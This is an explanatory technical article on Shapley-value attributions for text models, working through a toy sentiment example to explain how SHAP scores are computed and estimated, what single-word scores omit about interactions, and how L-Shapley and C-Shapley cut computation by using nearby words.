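# Shapley values for words, phrases and sentences: what word scores leave out, and what L-Shapley, C-Shapley and multi-level methods do about it

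## What is a word's Shapley value, and how is it computed?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly earned sum among the people who earned it. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the proceeds. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later borrowed it to explain predictions. They treat a model's inputs as the people and its output as the sum, so each input's score is its share of the output. For a text model, the inputs are usually words. If a program rates a film review as probably negative, each word's Shapley value is its positive or negative part of that rating.

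These scores became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented a framework called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, reviewed 41 methods in this family and objected that scores for single words oversimplify language, because a word's contribution depends so heavily on its context. The exact calculation is also infeasible for anything much longer than a sentence. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, reduced the computation with two methods that still score single words but compute each score from nearby words only. Other researchers addressed the objection about context by giving phrases and sentences their own scores. Both lines of work start from the same definition of the Shapley value.

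### Players, coalitions and the value function

A player is a unit of text that receives a score. In this section, each player is a word. A coalition is a set of players that stay in the text while all the others are masked, meaning replaced with something neutral. The value function $v(S)$ is the number the model returns when only the players in coalition $S$ are left.

The analyst chooses which number to take from the model. A common choice is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of some class. It is 0 when $p = 0.5$, positive when $p$ is higher and negative when $p$ is lower. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues instead used the log probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text.

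Take the three-word text "not really good" and a toy sentiment model. Let $v$ be the log-odds that the text is positive, with

- $v = 2$ if "good" is present without "not",
- $v = -1$ if "good" and "not" are both present,
- $v = 0$ otherwise.

These correspond to probabilities of about 88%, 27% and 50% that the text is positive. The word "really" has no effect in this model, which is unrealistic but keeps the example simple. With only three words, we can work out everything by hand.

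### How to take a word out

To compute $v(S)$, we have to decide what to put in place of the words outside $S$, because the model takes a whole text as input. Chen and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

One way to fill the vacant positions is with words from other texts in the data set. The analyst draws several texts, copies their words into those positions, runs the model on each result and averages the predictions. To evaluate the coalition that contains only "good", she might draw "a dull film" and "very very bad", then run the model on "a dull good" and "very very good". Each draw requires one model query, which is one run of the explained model on one masked text, so a hundred draws require a hundred queries per coalition.

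Filling the gaps from one fixed reference text takes less computation. In all their text experiments, Chen and colleagues used the padding token, a meaningless symbol that programmers add to short texts to bring them up to a standard length. The coalition {"good"} then becomes padding, padding, "good", and takes one query to evaluate. Chen and colleagues say the method works well when a suitable reference point exists.

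The choice of replacement affects the scores, sometimes badly. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that includes a person's gender as an input. With zero as the fixed replacement, the score for being male is 0 if the programmer coded male as 0, and −10 if she coded it as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Averaging over many substitutes avoids dependence on one arbitrary replacement, but the result depends on how the substitutes are drawn. Drawing them without regard to the remaining words produces phrases like "a dull good". Scores based only on substitutes that plausibly go with the remaining words are hard to estimate, and they spread credit among correlated inputs even when the model does not use all of them. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that both fixed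 replacements and indiscriminate draws can create unrealistic inputs and misleading scores, which is also a problem when testing explanations.

### From marginal contributions to the formula

Running the model on each word alone would miss the effect a word has in combination with others. Chen and colleagues give an example from a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" matters a good deal to the negative verdict, but it has no sentiment by itself, so its value alone would be about zero. In the toy text, "not" and "really" each score 0 alone, and "good" scores 2. These scores add up to 2, but the full text has a value of −1.

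Scoring each word by removing it from the full text has the same problem. Removing "not" raises the value from −1 to 2, so "not" scores −3. Removing "good" raises it to 0, so "good" scores −1. The scores total −4, but the full text's value is −1. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) calls this leave-one-out score the counterfactual index and shows that the scores need not add up to the value of the whole.

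Each of these schemes looks at a word in one setting only. The Shapley value uses all of them. The marginal contribution of word $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in value when one adds the word, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over every coalition that lacks the word. For a text of $d$ words, with $N$ the set of all of them,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

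Suppose we start from a fully masked text and uncover the words one at a time, in random order. The fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ are visible just before word $i$ is uncovered. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the words before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $d!$ possible orders. A word's Shapley value is therefore its average marginal contribution over all orders of uncovering. Every word keeps its position in the text, and only the order of uncovering changes.

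With three words there are six orders:

| Order of uncovering | "not" adds | "really" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, really, good | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, really | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| really, not, good | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| really, good, not | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| good, not, really | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| good, really, not | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **−1.5** | **0** | **+0.5** |

The sum over coalitions gives the same result. For "good", the four coalitions that lack it are the empty one, {"not"}, {"really"} and {"not", "really"}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

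$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac13(2) + \tfrac16(-1) + \tfrac16(2) + \tfrac13(-1) = 0.5.$$

Chen and colleagues read the same formula as two averaging steps. The first averages the word's marginal contributions within each coalition size, and the second averages those results over the sizes. Each size gets the same total weight, here a third, however many coalitions it contains.

The score of +0.5 for "good" is an average of 2 and −1, but "good" never adds 0.5 to any coalition. The objection to word scores is that such an average leaves out how a word's contribution depends on the other words present.

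### Four properties

Shapley arrived at the average by listing properties that a fair division ought to have and proving that only one rule has them all.

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of the full text minus the value of the empty text. Here −1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = −1. Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition to zero. A real model normally returns something other than zero for a text of pure padding, so for text the subtraction matters.
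- *Symmetry*: two words that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same score.
- *Null player*: a word that never changes the value receives zero, as "really" does.
- *Additivity across games*: if a value function is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those two. For a system that adds up the outputs of two models, one can explain each model separately and add the scores.

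The names of these properties can be confusing because they vary between papers. Chen and colleagues call the first property in this list "additivity", and Lundberg and Lee call a version of it "local accuracy". Below, "efficiency" always means the first property, which concerns the sum, and "additivity across games" always means the last.

In the toy text, the four properties determine the scores without any averaging. The value function $v$ is the sum of two simpler games. In the first, the value is 2 whenever "good" is present. The other words never change it, so they get zero, and by efficiency "good" gets the whole 2. In the second, the value is −3 whenever "good" and "not" are both present. "Really" again gets zero. "Good" and "not" are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets −1.5. Adding the scores from the two games gives −1.5 for "not" and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "good".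 Any value function is a sum of all-or-nothing games of this kind, so no other rule can satisfy all four properties.

Other lists of properties lead to the same formula. Chen and colleagues use one from H. Peyton Young's 1985 work, which replaces the null player and additivity across games with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a word adds at least as much to every coalition under one model as under another, its score under the first model must not be lower. These properties guarantee only that the rule divides $v$ fairly, and they hold even if masking produces a strange $v$.

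### The cost of the exact value

Each word is either in or out, so a text of $d$ words has $2^d$ coalitions, and the formula requires the value of every one. The same queries can be used for every word, but their number doubles with each word added. Three words require 8 queries and twenty require about a million. News items in one of the collections that Chen and colleagues used average 43 words. An item of that length requires 8.8 trillion queries, which would take about 280 years at a thousand queries a second. Their film reviews average about 325 words, and the number of coalitions for a review of that length has 98 digits.

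Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general. This means that no known method stays fast for every possible $v$ as the number of players grows, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Faster exact methods exist for models with a simple known structure, such as linear models and decision trees. For neural networks that read text, analysts estimate the values instead.

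### Estimating from random orders

The older of the two standard estimators simulates random uncovering directly. Irwin Mann and Shapley used it in 1960 on electoral-college voting games, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to explaining predictions in 2010. It draws a random order, queries the model on the fully masked text, then uncovers the words one at a time in that order, querying again after each. The difference between consecutive results is the marginal contribution of the word just uncovered, so a full pass takes $d+1$ queries and yields one contribution for every word. The estimator repeats this for $n$ orders and averages each word's contributions.

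The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the exact value. Its typical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

In the toy text, a single order gives "not" a score of either 0 or −3, with equal probability, while the correct value is −1.5. After four orders, the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.75, and there is a one-in-eight chance that all four orders agree and the estimate is again 0 or −3. Four orders is a realistic number, since Chen and colleagues gave each method in their comparison four queries per word, which is enough for about four orders at any text length.

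Using each order together with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation, and Mitchell and colleagues include this method in their experiments. In the toy text, one such pair gives the exact scores because "not" comes before "good" in one order and after it in the other, and no effect in this model involves more than two words. When three or more words act together, a reversed pair can still give inexact scores.

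### Estimating by regression: KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's estimator, KernelSHAP, takes a different route to the same numbers. It fits a simple additive formula to the model's behaviour on masked texts. The formula predicts the value of a coalition as a constant plus one coefficient for each word present, and the fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

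The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so in practice the formula must match the model exactly on both, which guarantees efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. An earlier method, LIME, also fits a linear formula to masked inputs, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, and its coefficients are generally not Shapley values.

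The weight depends only on the size of the coalition and is highest for the smallest and largest coalitions. In a ten-word text, a coalition of one word has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five words about 0.0014. There are many more coalitions of five, which partly offsets their lower weight, but if one draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weight, about two in five still have only one word visible or only one masked.

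For three words, the six coalitions between empty and full all have weight 1/3, so the calculation becomes an ordinary least-squares fit whose coefficients must sum to −1. The solution is −1.5, 0 and 0.5, which are the words' Shapley values. The fit is poor, since the fitted formula differs from $v$ by 1.5 on four of the six coalitions.

A real text has too many coalitions to include them all, so KernelSHAP samples some and fits the formula to those. Suppose it samples two coalitions of the toy text in addition to the empty and full ones. If it samples {"good"} and {"really"}, the fitted scores are −3 for "not", 0 for "really" and 2 for "good". If it samples {"not"} and {"really"}, the scores are 0 for "not", 0 for "really" and −1 for "good". In both cases the formula matches every query perfectly, but the scores are far from the true Shapley values.

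Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the estimate 250 times for one prediction on census data and split the error into bias, a consistent error in one direction, and variance, the scatter between runs. Almost all of the error was variance. They also proposed drawing each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the words it leaves out, and found that the estimates converged faster. In the toy text, two well-chosen pairs are enough for exact scores: {"good"} with {"not", "really"}, and {"not"} with {"really", "good"}. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) recommends against drawing the same coalition twice when there are few players, because repeated draws can leave the scores inexact even after $2^d$ queries, which would be enough to compute them exactly.

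Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries than random orders to reach similar accuracy. They tested this on two decision trees, one with 10 inputs and one that used only 3 of its 100 inputs, and repeated each estimate 200 times at every query budget. These tests give little evidence of how the methods compare on a neural network and a 300-word review.

Both estimators are noisy with few queries, because a word's marginal contribution can vary widely between coalitions and a handful of queries covers almost none of them. The contribution of "good", for example, was 2 in one coalition and −1 in another. The scores therefore depend on which coalitions were sampled. Chen and colleagues argue for a different approach because stable scores for a text with hundreds of words can require a prohibitive number of samples. More queries reduce the approximation error, which is the difference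 between an estimated score and the exact Shapley value, but they don't fix a badly chosen stand-in for missing words. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, KernelSHAP is only as sound as the value function it uses.

For texts too long to compute exact Shapley values, Chen and colleagues compared methods by masking the words with the highest scores and measuring how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. A larger fall is taken as a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects what the model does, not as a sign that the scores are close to the exact Shapley values.

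## What does a single score per word leave out?

To address their objection to single-word scores, Mosca and colleagues propose scoring longer units as well, up to whole sentences. For most text explanations they recommend hierarchical methods, which divide a text step by step into phrases and words and score the pieces at every level. They suggest L-Shapley and C-Shapley where a hierarchy is unnecessary and speed matters. But these two methods also score single words, so the objection applies to them as much as to ordinary Shapley values.

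Mosca and colleagues argue from how language works and don't determine exactly what word scores lose. The toy text "not really good" is short enough to show the loss exactly. Its log-odds are 2 if "good" is present without "not", −1 if both are present, and 0 otherwise. The resulting word scores are −1.5 for "not", 0 for "really" and 0.5 for "good".

### Interaction terms

Scores for single inputs capture interactions implicitly, as Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) write in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. In the toy text, "not" has no effect by itself, so its whole score of −1.5 comes from its interaction with "good". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is therefore inaccurate when it states that methods like Shapley values "do not consider interactions".

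An interaction is the part of the model's output that a set of words produces together and no smaller set of them produces. Any value function is a sum of such parts, with one term $m(T)$ for each non-empty set of words $T$:

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and mathematicians call the second formula the Möbius transform. For a single word, the term is the value of that word alone minus the value of the empty text. For a pair, it is the pair's value minus the value of the empty text and minus both single-word terms.

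In the toy text, the term for "good" is 2. The term for "not" and "good" together is −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3. All the other terms are zero, including the one for all three words. The two nonzero terms correspond to the two simpler games used earlier to derive the scores from the four properties.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its words. *InstaSHAP* (2025) states this as a general rule, which in symbols is

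$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

The words are uncovered in a random order. A term takes effect when the last of its words appears, and each of its words is equally likely to be last, so "not" and "good" each received half of their −3.

A word's Shapley value adds its own effect to its shares of interactions with other words, so the total doesn't show how much came from each. In a small transformer that Baniecki and colleagues trained to add integers, the score of a number after a minus sign came mostly from its interaction with the sign.

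The sum can even have the opposite sign to the word's own effect. Kang and colleagues give the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for which methods with one score per word rate both "never" and "fails" as positive. To use invented numbers, if "fails" alone lowers the log-odds by 2, "never" alone does nothing, and having both adds a further 5, then "never" scores 2.5 and "fails" scores 0.5. A reader could easily take "fails" for a mildly favourable word, although it counts against the film when "never" is absent.

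Equal division follows from the symmetry property, but it can seem unnatural for language. Most people would say that "not" reverses "good" and put the whole −3 on "not". Mosca and colleagues mention Asymmetric Shapley Values, a variant by Christopher Frye and colleagues that drops symmetry and lets the analyst build in a known causal order. If we average only over orders that uncover "good" before "not", "good" scores 2 and "not" scores −3. These scores are easier to read, but the analyst has to choose the order, and each word still has only one number.

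The interaction terms can't be recovered from one score per word, because infinitely many combinations of term values produce the same scores. A three-word text has seven terms but only three scores, and a ten-word text has 1,023 terms but only ten scores.

### Two models with the same scores

Consider a second model that simply adds up fixed amounts: −1.5 if "not" is present, 0 for "really" and 0.5 for "good". Its Shapley values are these same amounts, because each word adds the same to every coalition. Both models return −1 for the full text, and their word scores are identical. "Really" changes neither output, so four coalitions are enough to compare them:

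| Words left in the text | First model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "good" | −1 | −1 |

Deleting "not" from the full text raises the first model's output from −1 to 2, so the probability of a positive verdict rises from 27% to 88%. In the additive model, the same deletion raises the output from −1 to only 0.5, and the probability to 62%.

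Deleting "good" has opposite effects in the two models. The additive model's output falls from −1 to −1.5, as expected from the word's score of +0.5. The first model's output rises from −1 to 0 because "not" has nothing left to reverse, so someone who used the same score to predict the change would get the direction wrong.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of models with numerical inputs, $f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When all three inputs equal 1, both models return 3. If the analyst replaces missing inputs with random draws that average zero, every input scores 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in $x_2$ raises $f_2$ twice as much as the same increase in $x_1$, while the two increases have equal effects in $f_1$.

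Their other example shows why a score of zero can mislead. An invented admissions rule computes $f = g + d - 2gd$, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or −1 depending on the department. Applicants are admitted if $f$ is above zero. A woman who applies to department 1 gets $f = 0$ and is rejected, but a man who applies there gets $f = 2$ and is admitted, so gender decides the outcome. Yet the Shapley values for the woman's application are zero for both gender and department, because each input's own effect of 1 is cancelled by its −1 share of the interaction. A word with a score of zero may likewise have no effect, like "really", or large effects that cancel out.

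### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues went on to define a measure of what a score leaves out. Picture each coalition as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two coalitions that differ by one word. Every edge along which "good" enters the text carries the word's marginal contribution at that point, and every other edge carries 0. If "good" adds the same amount to every coalition, there is a value function whose differences along the edges are exactly these numbers. If it doesn't, a least-squares fit finds the value function that comes closest. The mismatches that remain on the edges are the word's Shapley residual:

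$$r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i.$$

Here $\nabla_i v$ is the list of numbers on the edges for word $i$, and $\nabla v_i$ is the list of differences in the fitted function $v_i$. The fitted function is 0 at the empty text and equals the word's Shapley value at the full text. The residual is zero only if the word doesn't interact with any other word.

We can leave "really" out of the toy text, which reduces the cube to a square. "Good" contributes 2 when it enters alone and −1 when it joins "not". The closest fitted function has the values 0 for the empty text, 0.75 for "not", 1.25 for "good" and 0.5 for both words. The value for both words is the familiar score of "good", and the mismatch on each of the four edges is either 0.75 or −0.75. To compare residuals, Kumar and colleagues divide the overall size of the mismatches by the overall size of the marginal contributions. This gives 0.67 for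 "good" and 0.5 for "not". In the additive model every residual is zero, so the two models have different residuals even though their word scores are the same.

Kumar and colleagues also tried the measure on a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. In one case, a light reading of 320 raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known to be 10. As a result, the score for light was close to zero, but the residual was large.

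A residual measures interactions in the value function, and some of these can come from the way missing inputs are filled in rather than from the model itself. Kumar and colleagues show this for the model $x_1 + 3x_2$, which is additive. If the substitutes for a missing input depend on the input that remains, and the two inputs have a correlation of $\alpha$, the inputs' scores at (1, 1) are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2, and the residuals grow.

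Residuals are hard to use on text mainly because the calculation needs the value of every coalition, which limits it in practice to 20 or 30 inputs. Kumar and colleagues intend the residual as a warning attached to a score, and note that nobody has yet tested whether such warnings help people make better decisions. A year earlier, some of the same researchers argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) that using Shapley values to measure importance creates mathematical problems, and that fixing them adds further complexity.

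### Does a score for the phrase bring the information back?

A set of words also has a residual, which is the sum of its members' residuals. The residuals of "not" and "good" cancel exactly. The pair adds −1 to the text whether or not "really" is present, so a single score of −1 fully describes its effect on the rest of the text. This seems to support Mosca and colleagues' remedy.

If we treat "not" and "good" as one player, that player scores −1 in both the additive model and the other one. We still can't tell which model we have from the word scores and the phrase score together, because the phrase score is the sum of the two word scores, −1.5 and 0.5. The score of any phrase that doesn't interact with the words around it is likewise the sum of its word scores. When a phrase does interact with those words, its score as one player can differ from the sum, and then it adds information.

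To distinguish the two toy models, we need to know either the value of "good" alone or the −3 joint effect of "not" and "good". Interaction indices, which score sets of words for their joint effects, are one way to report that joint effect. Whether longer units help therefore depends on how we score them.

### Additive scores and transformers

Like the toy model, real language models may not be additive. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, cannot be additive except in trivial cases.

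The proof relies on attention. At each layer, a transformer takes a weighted average of information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), with weights that sum to 1. Suppose a text just repeats the word "perfect". The average of identical items is the same however many there are, so the model returns the same output for one "perfect" as for five. An additive model adds the word's weight each time, so a transformer can't represent one unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

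The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in a transformer's input. With them, a network could in theory distinguish one "perfect" from five. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, and they ran their experiments on ordinary models with positional embeddings. They generated texts with an average length of 15 from a vocabulary of ten words, and drew the labels so that the true log-odds were an exact sum of word weights. They then trained the transformers BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts. The transformers' outputs barely changed with the number of times "perfect" was repeated. Simple fully connected networks learned the sum well.

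Each "perfect" should have had a Shapley value of 1.5 at any text length, but for BERT and GPT-2 the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Efficiency explains this pattern, because an output that barely changes as the text gets longer has to be divided among more words.

These results matter less for explaining one particular text. The proof compares texts of different lengths, whereas an analyst who replaces each removed token with a mask token keeps the length the same. An average over a fixed number of tokens is a sum divided by a constant, so the proof doesn't rule out a transformer that is additive across the masked versions of one text. Shapley values also don't require an additive model, because the formula works for any value function. The results are a problem mainly for people who use the scores to predict what will happen when words are removed.

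For that purpose, Leemann and colleagues propose a formula called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), which gives each token two numbers. The value $v(t_i)$ is the output for the token by itself, and the importance $s(t_i)$ determines how much the token counts among the others:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

In one film review, the word "the" had a positive value and a very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. The methods with one score per token had similar errors, and Leemann and colleagues suggest that a linear formula may not be able to do better.

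SLALOM gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance, but it still can't represent the toy model. Its output is always an average of the tokens' values, weighted by their importances. "Not" has a value of 0 and "good" has a value of 2, so no choice of importances can produce −1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

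### How much is lost on real texts

Later experiments measured the loss by testing how well a simple formula predicts the model's output on randomly masked texts. They usually report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier results in which SHAP scores had an $R^2$ below zero.

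That figure overstates how much a single score per word must lose. In the toy text, predictions from the Shapley values have an $R^2$ of about 0.05. The best formula with one number per word uses the same three word scores but starts from a constant of 0.75 instead of 0, which raises the $R^2$ to 0.53. Efficiency rules out that constant by requiring the formula to match the model on both the empty text and the full text. With hundreds of words, sampling error in the estimated scores can reduce accuracy further.

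A fairer comparison is with LASSO, a regression that fits one weight per word to the masked texts and sets many of the weights to zero. Butler and colleagues compared LASSO with their own method, which includes interactions, on film reviews, two question-answering tasks and captioned images. As they added more masked inputs, LASSO stopped improving but their method kept improving, and its reconstructions of the models' outputs were about 15 to 25% more faithful on average. Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% for an earlier method from the same group.

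These gains show that word scores miss something measurable on real texts, but they are much smaller than the gain in the toy text, where including the interaction raises $R^2$ from 0.53 to 1. They may be larger than for typical text, because Kang and colleagues chose tasks that require a model to combine information, and Butler and colleagues reused those tasks.

### The case for word scores

A summary is meant to lose detail, and the full list of interactions is too long to be useful to a human reader. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words, not counting larger sets. Baniecki and colleagues point out that such lists become hard to interpret as texts get longer or the sets get larger. Even a short selection takes work to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to preserve the accuracy of their formulas, and Kang and colleagues admit that reviewing interactions by hand can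 be slow.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises a related doubt about the interactions that Kang and colleagues' method produces. On one question-answering task, Kang and colleagues checked their results against supporting facts, the sentences that annotators had marked as needed to answer each question. The annotators didn't mark how those sentences combined, so the agreement doesn't show that people find combinations natural to read.

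Word scores are short by comparison. They all use the same unit, add up to the output being explained, and can be ranked. For ranking, the loss of detail may not matter much. In a test by Leemann and colleagues that depends only on how a method ranks the tokens, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032. The same SHAP scores had done clearly worse at predicting how far the output would move.

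Ranking words by their individual scores doesn't always find the most influential group of words. When Butler and colleagues used interactions to choose which inputs to remove, the model's output changed over 20% more than when they chose by LASSO weights.

Chen and colleagues introduce the Shapley value when discussing how to measure interaction between features, and they regard it as a principled way to reduce those interactions to one number per word. They would therefore not accept that Shapley values neglect context. Their only objection is the amount of computation the Shapley value requires.

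## How do L-Shapley and C-Shapley use word order to save computation?

Chen and colleagues designed L-Shapley and C-Shapley to reduce the number of model queries. Both methods still score single words, but they try fewer coalitions. L-Shapley (for "local") scores a word using only coalitions of nearby words. C-Shapley (for "connected") also requires those coalitions to be unbroken stretches of text.

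Chen and colleagues motivate both steps with the film review quoted earlier: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The exact Shapley value of "not" averages its marginal contributions to all 256 coalitions of the other eight words. Many of these coalitions probably add little information, because the effect of "not" on the output should depend heavily on whether "heartwarming" is visible and much less on whether "just", five words later, is visible. If so, two coalitions that differ only in "just" give nearly the same marginal contribution, so evaluating one of them is enough.

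### Neighbourhoods on a line

To define "nearby", Chen and colleagues treat the text as a graph. Each word is a node, and an edge joins each word to the next, so the graph is a line. The distance between two words is the number of edges between them. The neighbourhood of order $k$ of word $i$ is the word together with everything at most $k$ steps away:

$$N_k(i) = \{\,j : |i-j| \le k\,\}.$$

A word's neighbourhood of order $k$ has $2k+1$ words, or fewer near the start or end of the text. In the review, the order-1 neighbourhood of "not" is "is not heartwarming", and its order-3 neighbourhood runs from the first "It" to "entertaining".

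The line represents only which words are adjacent, not how they relate grammatically. "Not" applies to "entertaining" as much as to "heartwarming", but "entertaining" is three steps away because "heartwarming or" comes between them. The definitions work for any graph, and Chen and colleagues use the line for text and a grid of pixels for images.

### L-Shapley

L-Shapley applies the Shapley formula to the neighbourhood as if it were the whole text. With $n = |N_k(i)|$ words in the neighbourhood, the score is

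$$\hat\phi_i^{\,k} = \sum_{S \subseteq N_k(i)\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

At order 1, "not" can be added to four coalitions: the empty one, {"is"}, {"heartwarming"} and {"is", "heartwarming"}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the same as in any three-word text.

Every word outside the neighbourhood stays masked. In a review of 325 words, each query at order 1 therefore contains at most three real words and at least 322 padding tokens. The model never receives the full text, so the scores need not add up to its output for that text. Some later work that uses the idea keeps the surrounding text in place.

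The $2k+1$ words in one word's neighbourhood form $2^{2k+1}$ coalitions. The next word's neighbourhood drops one word on the left and adds one on the right. Half of its coalitions lack the added word, so they have already been queried for the previous neighbourhood. Each further word thus requires $2^{2k}$ new queries, and a text of $d$ words requires about $2^{2k}d$. The number of queries grows exponentially with $k$ but only linearly with the length of the text.

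At order 1, this takes four queries per word. A 43-word news item needs about 172, compared with 8.8 trillion for the exact values. The reduction is much smaller for short texts. For the nine-word review, order 3 is the lowest order at which the score of "not" depends on "entertaining". Order 3 takes 256 queries, not counting repeated coalitions, compared with 512 for the exact values.

The interaction terms show exactly what L-Shapley drops. Like the ordinary Shapley value, it gives each word an equal share of every term $m(T)$ that involves the word, but only for sets that fit inside the word's neighbourhood:

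$$\hat\phi_i^{\,k} = \sum_{\substack{T \ni i\\ T \subseteq N_k(i)}} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the toy text "not really good", the exact scores are −1.5 for "not", 0 for "really" and 0.5 for "good". "Not" and "good" are two steps apart, so at order 1 neither word's neighbourhood includes the other, and each word's score leaves out its share of their joint effect of −3. "Not" and "really" then score 0 and "good" scores 2, so an explanation of a negative verdict would consist of one strongly positive word. At order 2, every word's neighbourhood covers the whole text, so the scores are exact.

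The order-1 calculation saves no queries here, because the neighbourhood of "really" is the whole text and scoring that word takes all eight coalitions. The model's outputs for "not" and "good" together are available, but the formula doesn't use them to score those two words.

A joint effect can also be credited to only some of the words that produce it. Suppose three adjacent words in a longer text produce an effect of 3 together and nothing otherwise. At order 1, only the middle word's neighbourhood contains all three, so the middle word receives its equal share, which is 1, and the outer two receive nothing.

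Unlike random orders and KernelSHAP, L-Shapley involves no sampling, so repeating the calculation gives the same scores with the same errors. An average over enough random orders, by contrast, would eventually come close to −1.5 for "not". Within L-Shapley, only a higher order can reduce these errors, and raising the order by one multiplies the number of queries by four.

For large neighbourhoods, Chen and colleagues suggest combining L-Shapley with sampling, by averaging the word's marginal contributions over random orderings of the words in the neighbourhood. Each ordering takes two model queries, one just before the word is added and one just after. For L-Shapley of order 10, this avoids evaluating all of the roughly two million coalitions in a 21-word neighbourhood, but it adds some sampling error to L-Shapley's systematic error.

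### C-Shapley

Even with a small neighbourhood, L-Shapley uses some odd fragments. From order 2 upwards, its score for "not" depends on the coalition "It not heartwarming", in which padding has replaced "is". Chen and colleagues point out that such fragments rarely occur in real text and that the model may not process them sensibly. They expect "not" to add about as much to "It" and "heartwarming" together as to "heartwarming" alone, so C-Shapley leaves this coalition out.

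C-Shapley keeps only the coalitions that form an unbroken run of words once word $i$ is in place. If $\mathcal{C}_k(i)$ is the set of all runs that contain $i$ and lie inside its neighbourhood, and $u$ is the number of words in run $U$, the score is

$$\tilde\phi_i^{\,k} = \sum_{U \in \mathcal{C}_k(i)} \frac{2}{(u+2)(u+1)u}\,\bigl[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The weight is 1/3 for the word by itself, 1/12 for a run of two words, 1/30 for three and 1/60 for four.

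The neighbourhood of order 2 of "not" is "It is not heartwarming or". Sixteen coalitions in it include "not", and nine of them are runs. C-Shapley skips the other seven because they have gaps. In general, a run can extend 0 to $k$ words in each direction, which makes $(k+1)^2$ runs per word. Chen and colleagues therefore give the computation for the whole text as proportional to $k^2d$.

Removing an end word from a run leaves a shorter run, which needs no extra query, so only removing an inner word creates a new coalition. Away from the ends of the text, each word accounts for $2k+1$ runs and $k^2$ runs with one inner word missing, for a total of exactly $(k+1)^2$ queries.

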